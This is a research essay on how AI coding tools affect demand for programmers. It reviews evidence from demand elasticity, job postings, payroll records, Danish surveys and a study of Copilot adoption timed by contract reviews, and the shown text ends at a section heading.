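*Artificial Intelligence and Jobs* (Bessen, 2019) examines employment in industries where productivity rose for a century or more. During the nineteenth century, output per worker in US cotton mills grew nearly thirtyfold, but Americans bought a hundred times as much cotton cloth, so the mills needed more than three times as much labor. Later, similar productivity gains eliminated jobs. Mills weaving cotton and synthetic cloth employed over 300,000 production workers in 1958 and only 16,000 in 2011. Imports explain some of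 this loss, especially since the mid-1990s, but most of the decline in manufacturing jobs since the 1950s seems to come from technology and changing demand.

Bessen explains the reversal by a fall in the elasticity of demand:

| Product | Early elasticity | Late elasticity |
|---|---|---|
| Cotton cloth | 2.13 (1810) | 0.02 (1995) |
| Steel | 3.49 (1860) | 0.16 (1982) |
| Cars | 6.77 (1910) | 0.15 (2007) |

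These estimates are very rough. Bessen assumed a particular shape for the demand curve and left out substitutes and new products, although the model closely tracks the rise and fall of jobs in all three industries.

The elasticity falls because people have many uses for a product, some worth much more to them than others. People will buy cloth for a first set of clothes even when it is expensive, but for curtains only when it is cheap. As the price falls from a high level, many new uses become worthwhile. Eventually people have nearly all the cloth they want, and a lower price hardly changes how much they buy.

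The same could happen to custom software. Suppose 1,000 clinics could each use a custom program. It would be worth $10,000 on average, but less than that to many clinics and several times as much to a few. If these values follow an exponential distribution, one of several that Bessen considers, the elasticity at any price is that price divided by $10,000. Suppose also that programmers are the only expense and cost $100,000 a year each.

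| Price of a program | Elasticity | Clinics that buy | Years of programmers' work |
|---|---|---|---|
| $40,000 | 4 | 18 | 7 |
| $20,000 | 2 | 135 | 27 |
| $10,000 | 1 | 368 | 37 |
| $5,000 | 0.5 | 607 | 30 |
| $2,500 | 0.25 | 779 | 19 |

Programmers' work grows fivefold as the price of software falls to $10,000, then shrinks as the price falls further. Someone who saw only the first three rows might well conclude that cheaper software always creates jobs.

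Bessen argues that when demand is elastic, faster technical progress creates jobs faster. This is true up to the turning point, but faster progress also brings that point sooner, because it depends on the price. Output per worker in cotton mills rose by 3% a year between 1820 and 1900, a rate that doubles output in about 23 years. If agents doubled programmers' output in two years, the same gain would come nearly twelve times as fast. Partly for this reason, Bessen limits the optimistic forecast to ten or twenty years. New products can delay the turning point, because they give people new uses for the same kind of work.

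The historical comparison also assumes that machines take over only part of each job. Bessen found that only one of the 271 occupations in the 1950 census, elevator operator, had disappeared mainly because of automation. That is a strong precedent for partial automation, but Bessen wrote before coding agents existed. If agents could do the whole job, programmers would gain nothing from higher demand for software.

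### Is demand for software still elastic?

No one appears to have directly estimated the price elasticity of demand for software as a whole, or for custom software. An estimate for a single product wouldn't substitute for one, because a program that gets cheaper may simply take customers from its competitors.

Lu, Thompson and Tu, in *Computers and Packaged Software*, estimated how US spending on these goods responded to income between 1992 and 2003. They found that private firms' demand grew more slowly than income (a necessity), while households' demand grew faster (a luxury). In the simplest version of Bessen's model, income and price elasticities are equal, so firms' demand would also be price-inelastic. But that model describes consumers, and firms bought most of the software.

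The best indirect evidence comes from Bessen's *Why AI hasn't killed software developer jobs* (2026). Between 2003 and 2025, US software output per developer, adjusted for prices, rose 150%, yet the number of developers kept growing because total output rose even faster. Productivity growth sped up from 3.9% a year before ChatGPT to 6.0% a year from 2022 to 2025, while output has been growing by about 9.3% a year. Bessen concludes that, for decades, demand has been elastic enough for productivity gains to add jobs, and doubts that another 50% gain would be any different.

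These figures show that people want more software each year, but lower prices are only one possible reason. If prices fell as fast as productivity rose and caused all of the growth in output, the elasticity would be about 1.5. But businesses would have bought more software anyway as the economy grew and more of their work moved online. If demand would have grown by 3.3% a year at constant prices, the elasticity would be only 1. If it would have grown faster than that, the elasticity would be below 1, and productivity gains would have been holding back job growth.

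To measure how demand for software responds to price, economists would need to observe price changes that demand did not cause. Agents may provide some, because they have lowered the cost of writing new programs sooner than the cost of changing old ones. But a company that builds software for itself doesn't publish a price, so the data would be hard to collect. *When Digitalization Transforms Itself* (2026) also treats the size of the response as an open empirical question. It suggests the response could be large because agents can keep adapting a program as its users' needs change, so buyers may want continual changes instead of a finished product. Use of new apps has been flat, which suggests a weaker response among consumers.

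### Job postings since early 2025

Indeed Hiring Lab, the research arm of the job site Indeed, found in July 2026 that US postings for software developers had risen almost 15% since Anthropic launched Claude Code in late February 2025. Job postings overall fell 7% over the same period. Software's share of job postings also rose in most of the large economies it studied, though not in Germany or France.

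The rebound started from a very low level. In summer 2026, software postings were still 27.5% below their February 2020 level, while postings for all jobs were about level with theirs. The size of the rebound also depends on the starting date, because postings were falling at the time. The index in FRED's *Software Development Job Postings on Indeed in the United States* was 66.0 on February 7, 2025, and Indeed's percentages imply it was about 63 by the end of that month. Measured from February 7, the rise would be roughly 10%.

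Indeed's index of developer job postings kept falling for almost three months after Claude Code appeared and reached its lowest point, 61.1, on May 17, 2025, according to Boot.dev's *Learning to Code in 2026*. By November 2026 it had recovered to 81.6, only 18% below its February 2020 level. The index had peaked at 233.8 in 2022, so the market today looks much worse compared with that boom than with 2020. Boot.dev sells programming courses and acknowledges that good news about developer jobs helps its business, but the data come from Indeed.

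Agents could have caused the recovery in software postings by making new projects worthwhile. Other occupations exposed to AI also recovered, after falling the most between 2022 and 2026. Jobs with AI in the title accounted for 37% of the rise in software postings from May 2025 to May 2026. This fits with AI creating work for programmers, but some companies may only have added "AI" to the titles of jobs they would have advertised anyway. The job site Indeed cautions that many other things affected the market. Postings had also fallen so far that some recovery was likely without agents.

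### Slower growth in employment

Crane and Soto, economists at the Federal Reserve Board, studied employment in occupations that depend on programming, such as software developers, web developers and database administrators. They identified these occupations using a government database of job requirements. These "coders" made up about 3.7% of US workers. Their number grew by 4.9% a year before ChatGPT came out in November 2022, and has grown by about 1% a year since.

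Weaker growth in the industries that employ coders could have caused this slowdown, since interest rates rose in 2022 and people spent less online as the pandemic eased. To account for this, Crane and Soto calculated how many coders there would have been if each industry had grown as it did but kept coders at a constant share of its staff. Relative to that benchmark, coder employment still grew about three percentage points a year more slowly after ChatGPT's release. In most of their tests, they found no such slowdown in the occupations least exposed to AI.

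On a base of 5.7 million jobs, three percentage points a year adds up to about 500,000 jobs over three years. Crane and Soto don't conclude that AI eliminated 500,000 jobs from the economy. Many of these people probably found work elsewhere, and some may be using their programming skills in management or other occupations.

It is also uncertain how much of the slowdown AI caused. From 2022, a tax change required US companies to spread their deductions for software development over several years, which made programmers more expensive to employ. The gap widened mostly from mid-2024, when AI tools were becoming more useful, but a statistical test placed the break in June 2022, before ChatGPT. When Crane and Soto made their definition of a coder somewhat broader or narrower, about half of the results lost statistical significance. Companies may also have slowed hiring before AI made programmers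 more productive, because they expected it to.

This method can't show whether cheaper software creates jobs by raising demand. If agents had made software companies boom, the benchmark would have risen too, and coders could have fallen behind it even while their numbers grew quickly. Crane and Soto's historical test on bank tellers illustrates this. Cash machines took over much of the tellers' work but also made branches cheaper to open. Teller employment stayed flat from about 1980 but fell far behind the growth of banking.

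Any boost from higher demand should instead appear as growth in the industries that employ many coders, but so far it has not. Employment in those industries fell by about 1% a year after ChatGPT's release, having grown by almost 4% a year before the pandemic. Some of that decline was probably a correction after companies hired heavily during the pandemic, and by 2025 employment was about where the earlier trend would have put it.

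### How postings can rise while employment grows slowly

SIEPR's *What is really happening to jobs?*, a Stanford policy brief, cites both the slower growth in employment and the recovery in postings as evidence that AI is not causing large job losses. Postings can recover while employment grows more slowly than before, because postings measure openings rather than the total number of people employed. Suppose 100 of 1,000 programmers leave each year. Employment grows by 5% if companies hire 150 and by 1% if they hire 110. If hiring then rises 15%, from 110 to about 126, employment still grows by less than 3%.

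The periods also differ. Crane and Soto's estimate is an average over the three years after ChatGPT's release, which include the collapse in postings but only the first months of the recovery. If postings have led to hires since then, employment growth should have picked up in 2026.

The available counts of programmers all show growth, although they cover different groups of people:

| Count | Who it includes | Number | Change |
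|---|---|---|---|
| Official employer survey, May 2025 | Software developers | 1.69 million | Up 10% since May 2022 |
| Official count for 2025 | Developers, quality analysts and testers | 1.91 million | 10% growth forecast by 2035 |
| Bessen, February 2026 | Software developers | 2.5 million | Up more than 400,000 since ChatGPT |
| Crane and Soto, November 2022 | All coding-intensive occupations | 5.7 million | Up about 1% a year since |

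The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Software Developers, Quality Assurance Analysts, and Testers* forecasts 10% job growth over ten years, compared with 3.5% for all jobs in the agency's *Employment Projections* (2026). But that is only about 1% a year, the same slow rate at which coder employment has grown since ChatGPT's release.

Growth also varies by job title. *AI has torched the market for junior programmers* reports that in the year to May 2025, the number of software developers rose 2%, but the number of "computer programmers", an official category for people who write code to someone else's specification, fell 16%. Web developers fell 11% and data scientists rose 12%. The number of computer programmers has been falling for decades, as Bessen points out, so agents can't be the only reason. Employers may also have given some programmers a new title for much the same work.

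### More programmers but fewer juniors

Total employment can grow while junior employment falls. Suppose a group of companies employs 100 programmers, of whom 40 are junior. Agents halve the senior time each program takes and cut the junior time by three quarters. If customers then order 2.87 times as many programs, the companies need 86 seniors instead of 60, but only 29 juniors instead of 40. Total employment rises by 15%, to 115, so an economist who looked only at the total would miss the 28% fall in junior jobs.

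In this example, senior employment grows once demand has doubled, but junior employment doesn't grow until demand has quadrupled. Each group effectively has its own value of *A* in the formula, so the same elasticity can be high enough to increase senior employment but not junior employment.

Senior roles accounted for 71% of the rise in software postings in the year to May 2026. Boot.dev reports a similar difference in hiring, based on LinkedIn members who started new jobs. In December 2025 companies were hiring software engineers at 93% of the average rate in 2016, but entry-level engineers at 78%.

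Even a severe drop in employment among the youngest developers would barely change national totals. *AI has torched the market for junior programmers* estimates that developers aged 22 to 25 make up about 8% of the profession. If a quarter of their jobs disappeared, total employment would fall by only 2%, and modest growth among older developers would more than offset that.

### Software made by people who aren't programmers

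The formula assumes that programmers make all the additional software. *Jevons Inversion*, a blog post by davidsj, argues that other people may make most of it. Anyone who can use a spreadsheet well already understands data and conditions, and can describe a program to an agent, test it and ask for changes. Such programs can also be much simpler than commercial ones, because a tool for one person doesn't have to handle thousands of users or come with documentation. One example in the post is a program that takes seven minutes to make with an agent, saves two hours of manual work and is never used again.

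Companies that sell the tools report that many people are making such programs. *AI has torched the market for junior programmers* cites Vercel's figure that 63% of vibe coders aren't developers, and Lovable's that 60% of its users aren't. Lovable's users start more than 100,000 projects a day, according to the company. These companies have an interest in reporting large numbers, and a project someone starts may never become a program that anyone uses. Official statistics miss this work almost entirely, because a marketing manager who builds a sales report with an agent still counts as a marketing manager.

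The number of programmers needed could depend heavily on who makes the additional software. If output per programmer doubles and the elasticity of demand is 1.5, buyers want 2.83 times as much software. If programmers make all of it, their number grows by 41%. If other people make 45% of the additional software, the number of programmers stays the same. If other people make all of the additional software, half as many programmers are needed to produce as much as before.

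Many homemade programs take no work from programmers, because they would never have been worth paying for. But optimists expect job growth to come from new buyers who couldn't afford custom software before, and these buyers also have the most reason to make it themselves. Once an agent is good enough to help a programmer build a clinic's booking program for $2,500, the clinic may try to do without the programmer, like Schmidt's restaurant owner.

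davidsj expects programmers to keep the difficult work, such as databases, compilers and software where security is critical, but thinks this will employ fewer people than the profession does now. As evidence that such work is still hard for agents, the post describes an attempt to have Claude Opus 4.5 rewrite a database program in another language, after which most of the tests still failed. That was around the start of 2026, and agents have improved a lot since.

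Homemade software could also create work for programmers. An audit cited in *AI has torched the market for junior programmers* found critical security flaws that exposed users' data in 10% of vibe-coded apps. Somebody needs to fix those flaws, and a tool that spreads from one employee to a whole department will need maintenance. But people who built a program because they couldn't afford a programmer may not be able to afford one to repair it.

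## The fall in employment among young programmers and its possible causes

Payroll records can show a fall in young programmers' employment that national totals would hide. The best-known study of such records is *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, which Brynjolfsson and colleagues published in August 2025 and revised a year later with data through June 2026. In occupations exposed to AI, employment has fallen among young people but not among older people. It is much less certain how much of this decline AI caused, and coding agents arrived too late to have started it.

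### How large the fall is

The records come from ADP, which runs payrolls for employers across the United States. The economists followed firms that used ADP every month from January 2021, covering 3.5 to 5 million full-time workers each month. They divided occupations into five groups by AI exposure, scored by how many of an occupation's tasks a language model could speed up.

From November 2022, when ChatGPT came out, to June 2026, employment of 22- to 25-year-olds fell by about 11% in the two groups of jobs most exposed to AI and rose by about 10% in the other three. If the most exposed jobs had grown at the same rate as the others, they would now employ 110 young people for every 100 in 2022. They employ 89, which is 19% fewer. Nearly half of this gap comes from growth in less exposed jobs, such as nursing and warehouse work. Older workers show no such gap, and employment of 35- to 49-year-olds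 in the two most exposed groups grew by about 10%.

The 19% also covers many workers who aren't programmers, since the most exposed group includes accountants, receptionists and customer service staff. An appendix plots software developers separately, and the Stanford Digital Economy Lab, where the economists work, updates that series every month. As of July 2026, employment had fallen a lot among developers aged 22 to 25 and modestly in the next-youngest groups, but had grown among older developers. A good explanation therefore has to account for this difference by age.

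The gap was 15% in July 2025, when agents had been in wide use for only a few months, so they can't have caused most of it. Since then it has grown by a little over a third of a percentage point a month, compared with almost half a point a month before. This comparison is rough because the figures are rounded and developers are only a small part of the exposed group.

National surveys show a smaller gap. In the Census Bureau's American Community Survey, young people's employment grew only 2 percentage points less from 2022 to 2024 in the most exposed fifth of occupations than in the least exposed fifth, a difference that could be due to chance. In the ADP payroll records, the difference over the same period was 13 points. But in professional services, information and finance, where many programmers work, the gap was 21 points in the survey and 23 in the ADP records. The two sources differ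 mostly on education, health and public administration, so the discrepancy casts less doubt on the figures for programmers than on the overall figure.

The ADP sample has other weaknesses. It contains few small firms and no startups founded since 2021, so if a young programmer joined one instead of a large company, that would count as a lost job. About 30% of the records also lack a job title. Young people's employment in the most exposed fifth of occupations fell by 7% to 12%, depending on how Brynjolfsson and colleagues fill in the missing titles.

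### Hiring, automation and pay

Since 2022, hiring and separations have slowed for workers of all ages. Among young workers, separations slowed at least as much in the jobs most exposed to AI as in the least exposed, so the employment gap between these jobs comes from weaker hiring. However, the economists cite a study of unemployment claims in California that found suggestive evidence of more layoffs among college-educated workers in exposed jobs.

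Employment growth also varied with how people use AI in an occupation. Anthropic classifies conversations with its Claude models as automating or complementary, and Brynjolfsson and colleagues matched these classifications to occupations. Where automating use was one standard deviation higher, employment growth was about 10 percentage points lower at ages 22 to 25 and 4 points lower at ages 26 to 30. Among workers over 40, automating use had no clear relationship with growth, while growth was slightly higher where complementary use was more common. Interest rates or tax rules are unlikely to produce this pattern, so it is the study's best evidence that AI is involved.

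The classification is crude, however. A programmer who pastes in a failing script and asks Claude to fix the error counts as automating, despite still doing the job. Occupations with many tasks that are easy to hand over may also be the ones in which employers cut back on beginners in any slump.

Base pay has followed much the same path in jobs exposed to AI as in others, although weaker demand for young workers should eventually hold down their pay. For a while, young developers' pay grew somewhat faster than older developers', but this may only be because companies were hiring fewer of their lowest-paid engineers. Base pay also leaves out bonuses and company shares, which can be a large part of a developer's income.

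### What else could explain it

Occupations exposed to AI differ from others in many ways, so Brynjolfsson and colleagues checked whether the gap persists after adjusting for some of these differences. They do not claim to have measured the effect of AI. The table shows how much less young people's employment grew in the most exposed fifth of occupations than in the least exposed fifth, at firms with records going back to 2018.

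| Adjusted for | Difference in growth, ages 22 to 25 |
|---|---|
| Nothing | −17.9 points |
| Sensitivity to interest rates | −17.8 points |
| Whether people can do the job from home | −17.3 points |
| Share of job postings that offer remote work | −15.2 points |
| Share of workers with a college degree | −9.1 points |
| Interest rates, remote postings and degrees together | −8.0 points |

The difference is only weakly significant after the adjustment for degrees and not significant after the combined one.

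**Interest rates.** In *Looking for the Ladder*, Iscenko and Curto Millet argue that the main cause was the Federal Reserve's interest rate increases, which began in March 2022. Job postings in the occupations most exposed to AI peaked that March and April, more than six months before ChatGPT was released. About 38% of workers in those occupations are in information, finance or professional services, compared with less than 2% in the least exposed occupations. They consider these industries especially sensitive to the cost of capital. Both economists work for Google, which sells AI products and would benefit if the public stopped blaming AI, but the early peak in postings is a matter of record.

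Adjusting for interest rates hardly changes the gap. *Canaries, Interest Rates, and Timing* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026) attributes this to the fact that the jobs most sensitive to rates, such as construction, tend to have low AI exposure. But the sensitivity measure is based on rate changes before 2020 and mainly reflects industries that produce goods, so it could easily miss what happened in 2022 to software companies that depended on cheap money from investors. The better argument against interest rates as the cause is that the gap has kept widening even though rates have since stabilized and come down.

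Iscenko and Curto Millet also show how a hiring freeze at every level can look like harm to young workers. Suppose a profession has equal numbers of workers at every age from 22 to 65, hires nobody for a year and lays nobody off. Its 22-year-olds turn 23 and no new ones replace them, so the group aged 22 to 25 shrinks by a quarter. Older groups keep their size because younger colleagues age into them.

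This effect probably explains part of the difference between young and old developers. The difference can't come from a hiring freeze in 2022 alone, because people who were 22 then are 26 now, so hiring must have stayed low. Brynjolfsson and colleagues reply that firms cut hiring of young people in exposed jobs by more than this effect implies. They find a similar gap in jobs that don't require a degree, where exposed and other occupations differ less in how much they depend on new hires.

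Companies may have hired too many people during the pandemic and then cut back. Young people's employment in the most exposed fifth of occupations, relative to the least exposed fifth, rose by about 13 points from 2018–2019 to mid-2020 and has since fallen by about 30. The first 13 points of that fall reversed the earlier rise, and relative employment was back near its normal level by November 2022. The other 17 points came later, so the end of a temporary boom can't explain the whole decline.

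This is weaker evidence about programmers. The peak in mid-2020 probably reflects lockdowns, which hit office work less than other jobs. Software hiring boomed later, and developer job postings peaked in 2022 at more than twice their pre-pandemic level. Software hiring therefore had much further to fall after 2022 than hiring in exposed jobs in general.

The economists also repeated the analysis without computer occupations, and the estimate for the sample that starts in 2021 barely changed, from −19.3 to −19.0 points. Without technology firms it was −16.6. Accountants and clerks therefore show the same pattern, so a slump in technology can't be the general explanation. But a test that excludes programmers can't show why young programmers lost jobs. Young people's employment in the most exposed fifth of occupations fell by 21% in the West, compared with 7% to 9% in the South and Midwest.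 It also fell most in states that use Claude heavily, but technology companies may have hired too many people in those same states, so the regional differences don't settle the question either.

**Taxes on software development.** The 2022 US tax change raised the cost of employing developers. Brynjolfsson and colleagues mention it in a footnote and rely on the same test that excludes computer occupations and technology firms, which has the same limitation here. Other evidence suggests that taxes were not the main cause. The rule also made senior developers more expensive, yet their numbers grew. Young people's employment in exposed occupations has also fallen in Denmark, where US tax law doesn't apply. The rule may still have contributed by slowing hiring, which affects newcomers most.

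**Remote work and offshoring.** Beginners may be harder to train when a company's staff work from home, and some remote work can also be done in a cheaper country. In a 2026 study of online career profiles and job postings, the economists Lambert and Schindler found that AI exposure mattered much less for junior hiring once they accounted for remote work. But when Brynjolfsson and colleagues applied the same method to the ADP records, AI exposure still predicted a falling share of juniors among new hires, while remote work did not. One study defines juniors by role and the other by age, so the disagreement remains unresolved.

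A gap also appears in exposed jobs that people can't do from home, such as bank teller and receptionist, and neither remote work nor offshoring explains that gap well. But almost all programming can be done remotely, so both could still have affected programmers. None of these tests directly measures how many junior programming jobs moved abroad.

The pandemic disrupted schools and universities, and employers may have found recent graduates less well prepared. This explanation has the most support, because adjusting for the share of workers with degrees halves the gap. In the sample that starts in 2021, the gap falls further, from 19.3 to 5.9 points, and is no longer statistically significant. But AI substitutes for graduates' textbook knowledge, so the adjustment may also remove part of AI's effect. The economists therefore treat the estimates with and without the adjustment as a range.

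The low end of that range deserves serious attention for programmers. In occupations where at least 70% of workers have degrees, young people's employment has fallen about as much in jobs with little exposure to AI as in jobs with a lot. Most developers have degrees, so the fall in employment among young programmers may be part of a wider problem for graduates. Poor schooling can't fully explain the decline, because young people's employment also fell in exposed jobs that few graduates do.

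**Trends that began before ChatGPT.** Using the original version of the Canaries study, Iscenko and Curto Millet calculate that almost half of the fall in employment among young software engineers and customer service workers had happened by June 2023. Companies could not build ChatGPT into their own systems until March 2023, and OpenAI did not release a version with assurances about corporate data until August. Programmers already had Copilot, but it only autocompleted code. Companies across the country are unlikely to have reorganized their work around such tools within months.

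Brynjolfsson and colleagues largely accept this point. When they compare more and less exposed jobs within the same firm, which controls for anything that affected the whole firm, the decline becomes statistically significant only in 2024. They attribute the earlier losses at least partly to other causes.

The within-firm estimates have also become less certain. Under the original rules for which firms to include, the estimated decline for the most exposed fifth of occupations shrank from about 11% to 5% in the 2026 revision and is no longer statistically significant. The estimated decline for the second most exposed fifth is about 12%. If AI were the main cause, the decline should be larger in the most exposed group, which includes software developers.

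### Fewer openings for juniors, or higher requirements?

In *Generative AI and the Redefinition of Entry-Level Software Work*, Westby, Modestino and Cheng (2026) compared junior and senior developer jobs using nearly all US online postings. They counted a job as junior if it required at most three years of experience and as senior if it required four or more. Junior postings fell 14% to 15% relative to senior ones between the year before ChatGPT's release and the year after. Junior developer postings fell a further 11% to 13% relative to those in other computing occupations. Mechanical engineering, a technical job that AI affects less, showed no clear change.

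The average experience that employers required also rose by about four months, from 5.3 years in the third quarter of 2022 to 5.64 years in the third quarter of 2023. Almost all of this increase came from higher requirements for the same job titles, not from a shift toward more senior titles.

This may explain why Iscenko and Curto Millet, who also used Lightcast job postings, found instead that junior and senior openings fell roughly in parallel. They relied on Lightcast's seniority labels, which the company infers from job titles and descriptions. If an employer that used to ask its software engineers for three years of experience now asks for four, Westby and colleagues count a lost junior opening, but a label based largely on the title may not change. Iscenko and Curto Millet also looked at all highly exposed occupations, so a change specific to developers would be harder to see.

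Even if requirements did rise, AI may not be the cause. Employers can be choosier when many people are looking for work, and Westby and colleagues cite research showing that requirements rise in weak labor markets and fall in tight ones. Software hiring had just collapsed, so mechanical engineering is a useful comparison only if its job market weakened about as much. The rise in requirements also began almost immediately after ChatGPT's release, which raises the same doubts about timing as the early payroll losses.

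Employers also sought fewer beginners with skills in building AI. Junior developer postings that listed skills such as machine learning fell by 46%, from 1,915 in October 2022 to 1,029 in October 2024, while senior postings listing such skills fell by 9%. In the remaining junior postings, employers put more weight on problem solving and attention to detail than earlier trends would predict.

### Why other studies find little or no effect

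The strongest evidence against a large effect comes from Denmark. In *Still Waters, Rapid Currents*, Humlum and Vestergaard (2026) surveyed 25,000 workers at 7,000 workplaces in late 2024, covering eleven occupations highly exposed to AI, including software development. They linked the answers to official records of jobs, hours and pay. Two years after ChatGPT's release, chatbots had not measurably changed earnings or hours, and the economists could rule out average effects larger than 2%. An earlier version, *Large Language Models, Small Labor Market Effects*, reported the same for early-career jobs.

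In Denmark, young people's employment in occupations exposed to AI fell, but no more at workplaces that encouraged chatbots than at those that did not. This seriously weakens the theory that companies hire fewer beginners once AI does their work. The lack of an effect may be partly because users spent the time they saved on other tasks, as 85% reported doing.

The comparison could still miss effects that AI has on all employers. Even where employers did nothing to promote chatbots, about 40% of workers had used them on the job. Companies that haven't adopted AI may hire fewer beginners because they expect to need fewer soon. The two groups of workplaces would then look alike even though AI had affected both. Studies that compare adopting firms with similar firms elsewhere have the same limitation.

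A March 2026 study by Anthropic used a US household survey and a new score of each occupation's exposure to AI, based on how people use Claude. Computer programmers were the most exposed, with AI use covering 75% of their tasks. Unemployment had not clearly risen in the most exposed occupations since late 2022, and the method could have detected a relative rise of about one percentage point. Those figures miss graduates looking for a first job, so the study also counted how many people aged 22 to 25 started new jobs each month.

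Since ChatGPT's release, young people have started jobs in exposed occupations at an average rate 14% lower than in 2022. Workers over 25 saw no such drop. The result is barely significant, and some of the young people may have stayed in their old jobs, found different ones or gone back to school. Anthropic's figures diverge in 2024, the same year the within-firm decline in the ADP records became significant. This agreement between two separate sources makes it more plausible, but does not prove, that AI began to affect entry-level hiring around then.

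Much of the disagreement comes from what each study counts and whom it compares:

| Study | What it counts | Comparison | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brynjolfsson and colleagues | People on payrolls | Exposed and other occupations | 19% gap among young workers |
| Westby and colleagues | Postings, by experience required | Junior and senior developers | 14–15% relative fall in junior postings |
| Iscenko and Curto Millet | Postings, by inferred seniority | Junior and senior jobs in exposed occupations | Roughly parallel falls |
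| Humlum and Vestergaard | Jobs, hours and pay | Danish users and non-users of chatbots, and their employers | No measurable difference |
| Anthropic | New jobs and unemployment | Exposed and unexposed occupations | 14% fewer job starts among the young, no clear rise in unemployment |

Interest rates or a weak graduate job market could have reduced hiring in exposed occupations everywhere, and fear of AI, or hope for it, could have made all employers more cautious. Either would produce a gap in the payrolls and the US household survey but no difference between the Danish workplaces. These results therefore count against a large, immediate effect of using chatbots at a particular workplace, but they can't rule out a broader effect of AI on hiring.

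The main comparison by Westby and colleagues ends in late 2023, and the Danish records end in December 2024. Programmers were still mostly using autocomplete and chatbots then, so small effects through 2024 are weak evidence about how agents have affected entry-level hiring since.

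## What happens to hiring at firms that adopt coding tools

Payroll records and job postings show that job prospects for young programmers have worsened, but comparisons between occupations can confuse the effect of AI with that of anything else that hurt programmers after 2022. Comparisons between companies are also difficult because companies choose whether to adopt coding tools, and those that do may differ from those that don't in other ways that affect hiring. The study that best addresses both problems finds that GitHub Copilot led large companies to hire fewer junior software engineers, with no detectable change in their hiring of experienced ones. It covers the years when coding tools offered autocomplete and chat, and the evidence on agents is much less direct.

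### Adopters were already hiring faster

*AI-Assisted Programming and Labor Demand* (Raymond and Dillon, 2026) links GitHub's customer records to employment histories drawn mainly from LinkedIn profiles. It follows 5,414 companies that already used GitHub's platform for large organizations before the platform's version of Copilot went on sale in January 2023. They average about 8,300 employees and together employ 38% of US programmers. By June 2025, 62% of them had bought Copilot.

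The buyers were already larger than the other companies and hiring faster before they bought anything. They averaged 10,754 employees, compared with 4,218 at the other companies. Before the launch they hired 2.80% of their workforce each month, compared with 2.15%, and their software engineering staff grew by 15.6% in the year to September 2022, compared with 9.6%.

Such differences can mislead. Suppose two companies have 1,000 programmers each and lose 20 a month. One always hires 20 a month. The other hires 40 a month during a year-long boom, grows to 1,240 programmers, then goes back to hiring 20 just as it buys Copilot. Even if Copilot has no effect, it will seem to have halved hiring if we compare the second company's hiring before and after the purchase, and to have made that company 24% larger if we compare the two companies' headcounts.

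Raymond and Dillon's data contain the same contradiction. Relative to other companies, those that eventually adopted Copilot hired about 10% fewer technical workers after November 2022 than before, but their technical headcount was about 7% higher. Someone could therefore cite the same companies as evidence that AI destroys jobs or that it creates them.

Baird, Carpanelli and colleagues (2026), in *Firms' GitHub Copilot adoption and labor market outcomes for software engineers*, found that firms that adopted Copilot were 3% to 5% more likely to hire software engineers in a given month, mostly because of entry-level hires. If growing companies are more likely to buy Copilot, some or all of the extra hiring might have happened without it.

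### Contract reviews as a source of chance

To separate the effect of Copilot from the kind of company that buys it, researchers need something that affects when a company adopts Copilot but is unrelated to its hiring plans. Raymond and Dillon use the timing of GitHub contract reviews. Programmers at large companies can't install new software on their own, because lawyers, security staff and purchasing managers have to approve it. These people already meet about once a year to review the company's GitHub contract, so the review is the easiest time to add Copilot.

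A company's review date mostly depends on when it first signed with GitHub, often years earlier. Raymond and Dillon used the dates on file in December 2022, a month before the launch. A company with a review in February 2023 had an opportunity to buy Copilot earlier than one with a review in November, regardless of how many programmers either wanted to hire. The economists compared companies that had reached their review with companies still waiting for theirs.

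Twelve months after a review, companies were 19.3 percentage points more likely to have bought Copilot than they would have been without the review. There was no sign that companies bought early because a review was coming. In each of the months before the review, about 4% of the companies that had not yet bought Copilot did so, and the rate jumped in the review month.

Companies with early and late reviews had similar hiring rates, industries and shares of junior staff. Those with early reviews were larger, because GitHub's sales staff had pursued the biggest customers early in the calendar year, but the results barely change when Raymond and Dillon allow companies of different sizes and industries to follow different trends. Hiring of accountants, which a company-wide freeze should also have reduced, did not fall after reviews.

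Another concern is that companies might review contracts and set hiring budgets at the same time of year. Raymond and Dillon therefore repeated the analysis for reviews from a year earlier, before Copilot was on sale to these companies, and found no significant effect on hiring. But this test follows hiring for only two quarters after a review, while most of the decline after the later reviews came in the third and fourth quarters. Two quarters after a review, technical hiring was about 3% lower for the earlier reviews and 5% lower for the later ones, and both differences could be due to chance. The test therefore doesn't rule out a budget cycle specific to technical staff.

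### From 7.6% to 29%

In the twelfth month after a review, companies hired 7.6% fewer technical workers than companies still waiting for one. Economists call this the reduced-form effect, meaning the effect of reaching a review whether or not the company buys Copilot.

Most companies' decisions did not depend on the review. Some would have bought Copilot anyway, and others still didn't buy it. If reviews affect hiring only through Copilot, the whole 7.6% must come from the roughly one in five companies that bought it because of the review. The effect on those companies is

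*θ* = *ρ*/*π*

where *ρ* is the effect of a review on the logarithm of hiring and *π* is its effect on the probability of having adopted Copilot. In the monthly data, *ρ* is −0.079, which corresponds to the 7.6% decline, and *π* is 0.193. Dividing one by the other gives −0.41, so companies that bought Copilot because of a review hired about 34% fewer technical workers.

In the quarterly data, *ρ* is −0.073 and *π* is 0.215, so *θ* is −0.34. This is a decline of 29%, the paper's headline figure. The table shows the quarterly results by group, four quarters after a review.

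| Workers hired | Effect of a review | Rise in Copilot adoption | Effect of adopting because of the review | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All technical workers | −7% | 21.5 points | −29% | −61% to +9% |
| Junior software engineers | −10% | 21.1 points | −40% | −72% to +1% |
| Experienced software engineers | −3% | 21.1 points | −15% | −56% to +64% |
| Systems and infrastructure engineers | +5% | 23.8 points | +24% | −22% to +122% |

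The intervals are wide because dividing by about 0.2 multiplies any error in the hiring estimate by about five. All of them include zero, though barely for junior software engineers. In slides from July, Raymond and Dillon reported a 36% decline in technical hiring, with an interval from 3% to 65%, and a 45% decline for junior software engineers. The estimates have changed little since then, but the new headline figure is less certain. Copilot probably reduced junior hiring, but the 40% estimate is imprecise.

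Raymond and Dillon found no increase in separations after a review, and their monthly data rule out a rise of more than about 12%. They also found no detectable change in total technical headcount. The average company in the sample had 823 technical workers and hired 17.7 a month, so a 7.6% decline in hiring means about 16 fewer hires a year, or 2% of its technical staff. A study that counts employees instead of hires could easily miss a change that small.

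The companies also posted about 14% fewer technical jobs, although this estimate is only weakly significant. The time postings stayed open did not detectably change, which suggests the companies wanted fewer people rather than having trouble finding them.

### Beginners in jobs that are mostly coding

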